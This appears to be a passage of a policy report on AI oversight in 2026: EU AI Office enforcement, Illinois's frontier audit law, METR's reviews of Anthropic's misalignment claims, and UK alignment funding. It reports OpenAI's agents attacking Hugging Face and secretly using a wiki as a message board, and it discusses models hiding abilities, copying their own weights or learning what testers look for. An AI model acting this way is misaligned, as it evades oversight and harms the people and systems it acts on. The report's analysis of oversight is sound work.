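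A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities. Its members serve two-year terms and advise on which models to classify as risky and how to evaluate them, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel first met only shortly before August. Its members work part-time, so they can advise officials but can't replace people who run tests every day. The office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser on matters including testing.

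The AI Office has bought some of that work from outside. In 2025 it put contracts worth €9.08 million out to tender, in six parts called lots. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists five that each cover one kind of systemic risk, and the sixth is for software to evaluate AI agents. *Your AI Safety Org Could Get EU Funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives some of the budgets:

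- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: €1.8 million
- cyber offence: €2 million
- loss of control: €1.8 million
- harmful manipulation: €1.2 million

That leaves €2.28 million for the sociotechnical risks lot, which covers harms to society at large, and the software.

The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group that won the first lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* commits the group to describing how an attacker might use AI, building tests from those descriptions, and assessing frontier models. SecureBio (2026), another member, will develop the biological tests and had already won a contract for similar work from the American centre. The EU would probably have struggled to recruit such specialists itself. Its independence rules concern ties to developers, so SecureBio's link to the US government would not count against it, even though that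 government has since shown that it wants a say in who tests American models.

The whole tender is worth about £8 million, an eighth of what AISI receives in one year. At the illustrative prices used for AISI, the cyber lot would pay for hacking tests on about 15 models, or on only one if each attempt gets a billion tokens. Either would leave little or nothing to pay the people who design the tests. Free access from developers would make the testing much less expensive.

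### The wait for Mythos

The EU's weakness was already visible in the spring, when it tried to get access to Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Commission officials were travelling to San Francisco to ask for access at the end of May, more than six weeks after AISI had published its findings on the model. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to a new OpenAI model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* says Anthropic turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once its powers began in August.

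Anthropic then agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. Some of the delay that followed was on the European side, because the two still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The American export controls then interrupted the process on 12 June. On 1 July the Commission said the offer had still not led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

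By 10 September, ENISA was testing the newer Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The powers may have helped ENISA get access, since the companies knew that the Commission could now insist on it. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and ENISA is separate from the AI Office.

### The first weeks of enforcement

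The Commission began with its mildest power, the request for information. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title suggests, and that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

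Cornelißen reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and security and others about copyright and transparency. Most went to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office informally. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one, only that it was in close contact with both.

A harder case, involving OpenAI, soon followed. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, had already complained that the EU learned from "a company blog post" about the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but did not say when. The date matters because Article 55 requires a report "without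 undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks.

On 11 September, the day researchers disclosed another attack by OpenAI's agents, Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. By then the Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation or a fine. This is weak evidence that it is timid, because six weeks is a short time for a new regulator and a fine requires preliminary findings and a reply.

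### Legal power with few engineers

The Mythos dispute is good evidence that developers value a capable tester. AISI had no power to demand the model, but got it months before the EU. The EU could not demand it then either, because its powers had not started. The dispute therefore can't show how much those powers are worth, or whether legal power without technical staff achieves less than voluntary access with them.

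The Commission argues that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", in Regnier's words, and that its powers have some effect even when unused. A developer has a reason to answer an informal request if it knows a formal demand may follow. The Commission can also point to its panel, its contractors, the new posts and a secure channel through which people working with developers can report violations. These reports can reveal things about a company that testing its model would not.

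For some tasks, a small office with legal powers is better placed than a large laboratory without such powers. Finding out whether Juniper's filter was off, for example, requires logs and people who can read them. The office can also reach companies that would never volunteer. The American centre has agreements with five developers, while the AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30.

The claim is much stronger for evaluations. The right to inspect a model's weights is of little use to an office that has no staff free to inspect them, and the office also needs competent staff to interpret contractors' results. The Commission also needs better evidence than AISI does. AISI can tell a developer about a fault and let the developer's engineers check it. If the Commission wants to impose a fine, it must defend its findings against up to 50 pages of objections, and then perhaps in court.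 AISI's ten runs of Mythos were enough for a public warning, but a company's lawyers would challenge such a small sample.

With its current staff, the AI Office is likely to be better at checking what companies do than at discovering what their models can do. More money could change that faster than Britain could pass a law giving AISI comparable powers. The Digital Omnibus added Article 64(3), which requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the EU's budget negotiations. If half of the 40 advertised posts went to the evaluation unit, it would have 56 people, about half the number of technical staff at AISI.

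## Illinois's law requiring independent audits

Illinois has ordered developers to hire private auditors, whereas the European AI Office has to find its own staff and contractors to check developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audit requirement starts in 2028, so nobody has carried out one of these audits yet. But researchers in India have tested what happens when companies choose their own auditors, and Anthropic has let outsiders review its claims about risk.

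### Which companies need an auditor

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Juniper, the previous section's invented model, took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so it would fall under the European rules but not the Illinois ones. A successor trained with three times as many operations would just exceed the Illinois threshold.

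The law requires an auditor only for a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a frontier model and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This spares small companies a heavy cost, but it also exempts a start-up with revenue of $400 million, even if its model is as dangerous as any on the market.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster notes, and from that day large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. From 1 January 2028 they must also hire an auditor every year, and a company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to comply. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028. Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers amended the bill to clarify the auditors' qualifications, the content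 of the audit and the protection of company secrets, after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency raised concerns.

### What the auditor checks

The audit covers section 10 of the Act, which requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model might do so by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

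The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models and risks from the company's own use of its models. Section 10 also requires the company to publish a report with each new model and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

The Act lists topics that a developer's framework must cover but sets no level of safety. Juniper's developer could promise to screen every conversation about nerve agents, or merely to "consider appropriate screening", and the auditor would have to assess it against whichever promise it made. The vague promise is much harder to break, and a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so the law gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that weakens an existing promise must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which should embarrass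 some companies out of doing so, but this rule doesn't affect a developer whose promise was vague from the start.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require published frameworks and incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as following one template. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline. The law firm Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement in the other two states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a move from documents that developers write to independent verification.

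Suppose Juniper's developer leaves its nerve-agent filter off for six weeks and nobody gets hurt. The company wouldn't have to report this in Illinois because it isn't a critical safety incident, a term that mostly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers. Without an audit, outsiders would probably find out only if an employee spoke up or an official happened to investigate. An auditor with the filter's logs should notice the gap, and would have to describe it in the audit report if it was a material deviation from the framework.

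The auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident to the state, because that duty is in section 15, which is outside the scope of the audit. But the framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so a thorough auditor would probably notice if a report was missing.

### Who may audit, and who reads the report

An auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring a few specialists. The state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice of auditor.

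Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would surely count, but it is unclear whether a consultancy's other work for the same developer would, even if it earned ten times the audit fee. The Act also doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep a client. The auditor must, however, disclose in its report any conflicts of interest among its staff.

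Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require them to read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The lead auditor signs the final report, which must assess whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and examine the developer's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible.

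The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for the report, the developer may still black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details. It is strange for a state to order an audit without giving itself a clear right to read all of it. However, another clause exempts unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps in a lawsuit.

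The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015% of revenue, whereas the European Commission could fine the same company up to 3%. A thorough audit might cost more than the $1 million maximum fine for a first failure to have one. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

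### When polluters chose their auditors

An auditor who reports a serious breach gives the attorney general evidence against a paying client. Although the law bans fees that depend on the result, auditors may still be tempted to be lenient because the developer can hire a different auditor next year.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan measured how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. For two years, the researchers changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. They also had independent engineers back-check a random sample of the auditors' measurements by repeating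 them. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants), with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

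| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed fee | The developer, whatever the result |
| Who repeats the checks | No systematic back-checks | Independent engineers, on a random sample | Nobody has to |
| Government approval of auditors | Yes | Yes | No |

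The Illinois system looks much more like the Gujarat system that failed. It even lacks the official certification that Gujarat's auditors had, though that certification evidently did not keep them honest.

AI auditors may do better than those in Gujarat, because a large accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small laboratory and because journalists and rivals watch AI developers closely. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show that random assignment would work without back-checks. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but a judgement about whether a model is safe is harder to recheck. Biased AI audits are therefore harder to catch, which strengthens the case for taking the choice of auditor away from the developer.

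### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Even an honest auditor may not have enough evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. These reviews are voluntary, and they examine whether the company's conclusions are right, which is harder than checking compliance.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument partly on eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice, and log files cannot settle a claim like this.

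In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

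The reviewers could therefore test the company's reasoning and compare its public and internal accounts, but they couldn't check whether the internal report was complete. Their reassurance also won't hold for long, because it depends on the models being too weak to do great harm. A developer that releases a model every 120 days will release about three between yearly audits.

An earlier review shows that outsiders can also catch plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, but found its evidence inadequate. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's case relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 had answered "no" and were a random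 sample, about one in six of the wider staff could still plausibly have answered "yes". METR based its agreement partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, and said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the original report alone.

Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team "employee-like access". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Illinois's auditors will face similar uncertainty, because developers must define thresholds in their frameworks. If a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model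 passes a threshold, an auditor who can conclude only that the model might have passed it cannot confidently certify either compliance or a breach.

Better access let METR's reviewers learn more than they had in October, but it also made their work harder for readers to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose how far they depended on the redacted evidence.

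Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, shares a research centre with some staff of AI companies, and accepts free use of their models, though it does not take their money. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at these companies. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that those supervisors work for the government, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

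METR's criticism of the August report suggests that it isn't simply deferring to its hosts. But Gyges is right about the access, and 35 people cannot monitor a company with thousands of employees. The Illinois law fixes part of this because Anthropic could not opt out of having an auditor, though it could still replace one it found too strict.

### What the state would have to supply

The hardest part of requiring audits is setting a standard to audit against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR, would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the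 investigators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but a weaker one to checking whether a filter ran or who copied a model's parameters. A state could write precise rules for those checks now and leave the larger questions to researchers. Some relevant standards already exist. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, covers the bodies that certify organisations against it. Both deal with management processes, so a well-run developer could be certified even if its model is dangerous.

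Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, based on how deeply an auditor looks. Illinois could require a particular level and raise it as methods improve. At present, a developer might satisfy the law with an audit that relies heavily on what the developer tells the auditor. Anthropic's published criteria for evaluators are stricter than the Act in one way, because they rule out financial or operational dependence on the company as well as owning its shares. An auditor that earned most of its income from one developer would not meet that standard, but might still qualify under the Act.

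Someone also has to decide which auditors are competent and bar those who do bad work. The Pentagon relies on accredited assessors to certify its contractors' cybersecurity. The federally funded laboratories that Liu proposed for checking the NSA could do some AI audits. Illinois may struggle to build a system for accrediting auditors when the Act covers only a handful of companies. The Act lets the state accept compliance with a federal law or guidance instead, if the federal audits are at least substantially equivalent, so Congress could set up a federal system to replace the state's.

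Random assignment would be simple with a list of accredited auditors. An official would remove those with a conflict of interest and draw from the rest. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle, but even if only two auditors were available, a developer would have less power over them if it could not choose between them. Central payment would be even easier, because large developers already have to pay the state a share of the cost of administering the Act, and lawmakers could add audit fees to that charge. If eight developers each needed an audit costing $3 million, the fees would total $24 million a year.

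Back-checks would cost less, because a second team would only have to repeat part of the work. If an auditor had wrongly cleared three breaches and the state re-examined a random fifth of all the findings, it would have about a half chance of re-examining at least one of the three (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). That is a serious risk for an auditor that could lose its accreditation.

The secrecy rules make this difficult. If the developer has forbidden the auditor to take notes or copies, the second team may have nothing to re-examine. The Act requires the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but not to keep the auditor's working papers. The state could have those papers sealed and stored on the developer's premises, where the second team could read them without removing anything.

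Redactions also need to be checked, since the developer decides what to black out. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. Illinois could similarly ask its auditors to compare the redacted and unredacted versions of their own report and state publicly whether the cuts would mislead a reader.

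## Public money for alignment research: the UK's Alignment Project

The auditors that Illinois requires will have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Governments can pay researchers to look for one as part of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under human control. The British government funds some of this research through the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI launched in 2025 for universities, non-profits, start-ups and independent researchers anywhere in the world.

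### What the grants buy

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives applicants two problems to choose from: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and how to build systems that don't try. Suppose Juniper, the invented model from earlier sections, runs a company's servers. Research on the first problem might produce a monitor that stops Juniper from copying its own parameters to an outside computer, and research on the second might produce a training method that makes Juniper less likely to try.

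A government that pays for a test gets a result about a particular model, but with a research grant it pays for people's time without knowing whether they will find anything. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. This gives it some protection against funding a team that does no work, but a team could still do everything it promised without learning anything useful.

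The UK government announced the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million in funding (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and others joined and added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), or about a fifth of the total.

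The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in 13 of those submitted. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. Most projects last six months to two years. Their fields include mathematics, economics, cognitive science, cryptography and learning theory (the mathematical study of how machines learn from data).

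### Three of the sixty projects

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where each piece of web text came from and how trustworthy it is. It could, for example, record a claim from a forum as something a user wrote rather than as a fact. Another part proposes hypotheses, and a third checks them. The last two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few aims of its own as possible.

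Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Some overlap between advisers and applicants is hard to avoid in a small field, but AISI did not say in its announcement whether he had any part in the decision.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues study how rules and information affect behaviour. They are applying this to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember. A developer can erase an AI agent's memory of earlier tests, which an employer cannot do with a worker. This may make it harder for the agent to learn what the testers look for.

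Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Many parameter settings can fit the training data about equally well, and developers find it hard to predict which one training will reach. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, reaches the possible outcomes according to a known probability distribution. They will test whether it works at a useful scale and whether it can steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

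These descriptions are mostly of plans. AISI announced the grants in February 2026 and projects last a year by default, so most teams have probably not finished. It is too early to say whether the money has made any AI system safer.

### Safeguarded AI and its changes of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, runs a programme more than twice as large as the Alignment Project. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. AISI invited ideas from many fields, whereas ARIA appointed a director with a single plan and paid teams to build parts of it.

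The plan was to let AI control systems such as power grids only with a mathematical guarantee. Engineers would write a model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI system would then design a controller and produce a certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the certificate.

For a simple system, the certificate can be a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that behaves like energy. If V is zero in the desired state, positive everywhere else, and always falling until the system gets there, the system keeps moving towards that state. Finding a suitable V may be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so people can leave the search to an AI they don't trust. The guarantee still depends on the engineers' model, so it doesn't cover storms, for example, if they left those out.

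In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised machine learning for this work, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities "by default". ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the machine learning, 30% of the programme's budget, into tools for writing and checking proofs. It later also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

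The programme had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check its work in this way. By May 2026, Nora Ammann had taken over from Dalrymple. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan, she considered timely international agreement on this less likely. She now aims to make society more resilient, for instance with software that comes with a proof that it is secure.

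ARIA did avoid spending £18 million on abilities that developers were about to produce anyway, though teams had already prepared applications that went to waste. A programme with one director can change its plans quickly, but a wrong forecast by that director affects everything it funds.

The Alignment Project spreads this risk. If each of its 60 projects had an independent 2% chance of an important result, the chance of at least one would be about 70% (1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70). If all 60 relied on the same mistaken idea about how AI works, the chance would be close to zero. This is a good reason to fund economists as well as computer scientists.

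Canada joined Britain's fund instead of running a separate competition. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation and a partner in the fund, advertised the call to its own researchers (Davidson (2025), *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). The AI Security Institute (AISI) lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. However, partners depend on Britain's timetable. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely" and mentions only further academic grants.

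### Computers for academics

A university can pay a mathematician's salary more easily than it can pay for large experiments on AI models. At the Alignment Project's launch, Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. If the 60 projects shared the full amount equally, each would get about £83,000. At this report's earlier illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that would buy about 22 billion tokens, enough for about 220 attempts at a hacking test as large as the one AISI gave Mythos.

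Companies also offer credits directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of up to $50,000 each in credits for safety research on open-weight models. Such credits are useful, but the company chooses who gets them and what recipients can run.

Academics are less dependent on that choice when they can use publicly owned computers, because they can train models from scratch, change their internal workings, and repeat experiments to check whether the first result was luck. The Stanford project needs this access because it changes how models are trained, which researchers can't do by sending questions to a finished model. UKRI, the national research funding agency, plans to spend up to £250 million on cloud capacity for the AI Research Resource, the public computing service that AISI also uses. That is more than nine times the Alignment Project's fund,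 although the capacity will serve all kinds of AI research.

Publicly funded computing doesn't give academics access to the strongest closed models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that outsiders often struggle to do work that depends on them. Unless developers also agreed to share access to these models, better public computing would mostly help research on theory, small models and open-weight models.

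### The economic argument

Alignment research can be a public good, which in economics means that many people can use it without using it up, and that it is hard to keep from those who didn't pay. Suppose a method for detecting hidden aims in AI models costs £10 million to develop and would be worth £4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain £20 million, but none would pay £10 million for a £4 million benefit, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay. The public would also be safer, but it has no say in whether the method is funded unless a government acts on its behalf.

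Developers fund a lot of safety research, partly because customers want reliable products. The UK government argued at the project's launch that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to adopting AI. A critic could fairly object that taxpayers are then paying for product development by some of the world's richest companies. That objection is a good argument for making developers contribute more, but a weaker one for letting them choose the research.

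Developers tend to favour work that helps with their current models. OpenAI accepts that the leading companies have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of research, and it wants outsiders to explore ideas that may not fit any company's plans. Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research, argues that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Resolution was raising money when it made this argument, but OpenAI had less incentive to acknowledge the companies' limits.

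### Would it have happened anyway?

Public money is poorly spent on research that someone else would have funded, even if the research is useful. For its smaller Challenge Fund, which gives up to £200,000 per project, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (*Grants*). The Alignment Project's five published criteria are relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability to deliver, so an applicant could meet all of them with a project that already had a donor.

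The funding's effect probably differs between the three projects described above. LawZero was already developing Scientist AI, so the grant is more likely to have sped up or expanded the work than to have caused it. Bergemann and Morris could easily have worked on other economics instead, and one of the fund's purposes is to draw such researchers into alignment. The Stanford team already had its method but may have needed the money to test it at scale.

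AISI could learn more about the grants' effect by following up the 41 shortlisted applicants it rejected. The grants added little if most of those applicants did the same research with other money, but probably mattered a great deal if most dropped it, even allowing for the winners' somewhat better proposals.

Private money has also grown quickly. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. The British fund's initial £15 million (about $20 million) was a large addition to that. But in 2026 Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, awarded up to $160 million to Resolution alone, more than four times the Alignment Project's total. A shortage of money is now a weaker reason for public funding. The better reasons are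 that governments can support people whom donors don't know, and can do so without relying on fortunes made in AI. The Alignment Project is only partly independent of that money because AI companies helped pay for it, though OpenAI says its grant did not influence which projects were selected.

### Slow grants in a fast field

AISI planned to make its decisions by 19 November 2025, 16 weeks after the launch. It announced the awards on 20 February 2026, more than 29 weeks after the launch, although the winners may have heard sooner. A developer that releases a model every 120 days would release four or five between the launch and the end of a one-year project. Research on the faults of a particular model could therefore be out of date by the time it is published. A theorem about incentives would stay useful for longer, so slow public grants are better suited to theory than to fixing current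 models.

Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It was considering one organisation whose founders it could easily assess, while AISI had to compare 800 applicants it didn't know. A government that copied Coefficient Giving's faster method would probably end up funding people it already knew.

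UKRI uses staged funding for two new public laboratories for AI research in general. It gives each about £8 million at first and releases the rest, up to £60 million in all, after an assessment in autumn 2026. The Alignment Project could similarly give small grants within weeks and reserve most of its money for teams with promising early results.

The fund has also lost people who know how to run it. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and two members of the alignment team that managed the project. AISI gave no reason for not planning a similar round in 2026, but these departures probably made one harder to run.

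### Computing or judgement

If AI systems can do alignment research, a government might do better to buy them computing time than to pay professors. Resolution is betting partly on such automated research. It considers automated experiments feasible because coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025. It also cites frontier models' progress in mathematics, including the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

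If agents can run experiments reliably, computing is most worth paying for when a problem has a trustworthy score, because an agent can keep trying methods and measuring the results. But a method that raises a small model's score may not work on a frontier model that hides its faults. The public-good argument for grants is also weakest for these problems, because developers have the agents, the computers and a commercial reason to fix measurable faults.

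Someone still has to decide which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Resolution says that current models judge this less well than the best human researchers, and that mistakes in work that depends on this judgement can be very hard to catch. It isn't confident that automation will succeed in time. Resolution has little reason to exaggerate the models' poor judgement, because it wants donors to buy it a great deal of computing power.

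A funder needs the same judgement to choose between proposals. Suppose a human reviewer picks the better of two proposals 80% of the time and a model does so 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of three humans would be right about 90% of the time and a majority of three models about 65%, so adding reviewers would widen the gap. Models trained on similar data probably make similar mistakes, which would lower their figure.

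As long as models are weaker at judgement than at running experiments, public funders should probably spend more on people who choose problems and work out how to measure them. Once there is a good measure, agents may be able to do much of the rest. This judgement is also cheap. If three reviewers had spent four hours on each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals at £100 an hour, it would have cost about £120,000, less than 0.5% of the fund. AISI could afford to double that, but it would have to find the reviewers. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that its own hiring may make the shortage worse.

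## Earlier buying rules: car safety and defence cybersecurity

Alignment research may take years to make any AI system safer, but a government can also ask for a safer product the next time it buys one. American agencies did this with cars, and later with defence contractors' computer networks, long before they adopted a contract clause for language models in October 2026. Within about two years, carmakers were fitting nearly all their cars with much of what the government wanted, though government orders were only part of the reason. Many defence contractors claimed to meet the security rules when they did not.

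### Seventeen standards for government cars

American carmakers of the 1950s came to believe that safety did not sell. *Safety Sells*, a history of the air bag (Albaum, 2005), traces this belief partly to Ford, which advertised safety features in its 1956 models and was then outsold by Chevrolet. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, spent years on a bill to make at least the government's own cars safer. The House passed it in three successive sessions, but the Senate did not take it up until 1964, after Senator Magnuson traded his support for Roberts's help with a bill on medical care for fishermen.

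*Public Law 88-515* (U.S. Congress, 1964) barred federal agencies from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices that the General Services Administration (GSA) required. GSA had a year to publish its standards, which would apply to cars built at least a year and 90 days after publication. It issued 17 standards on 30 June 1965, so they took effect in late September 1966, as the 1967 models went on sale. By October 1966 the list had grown to 26 features, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1966).

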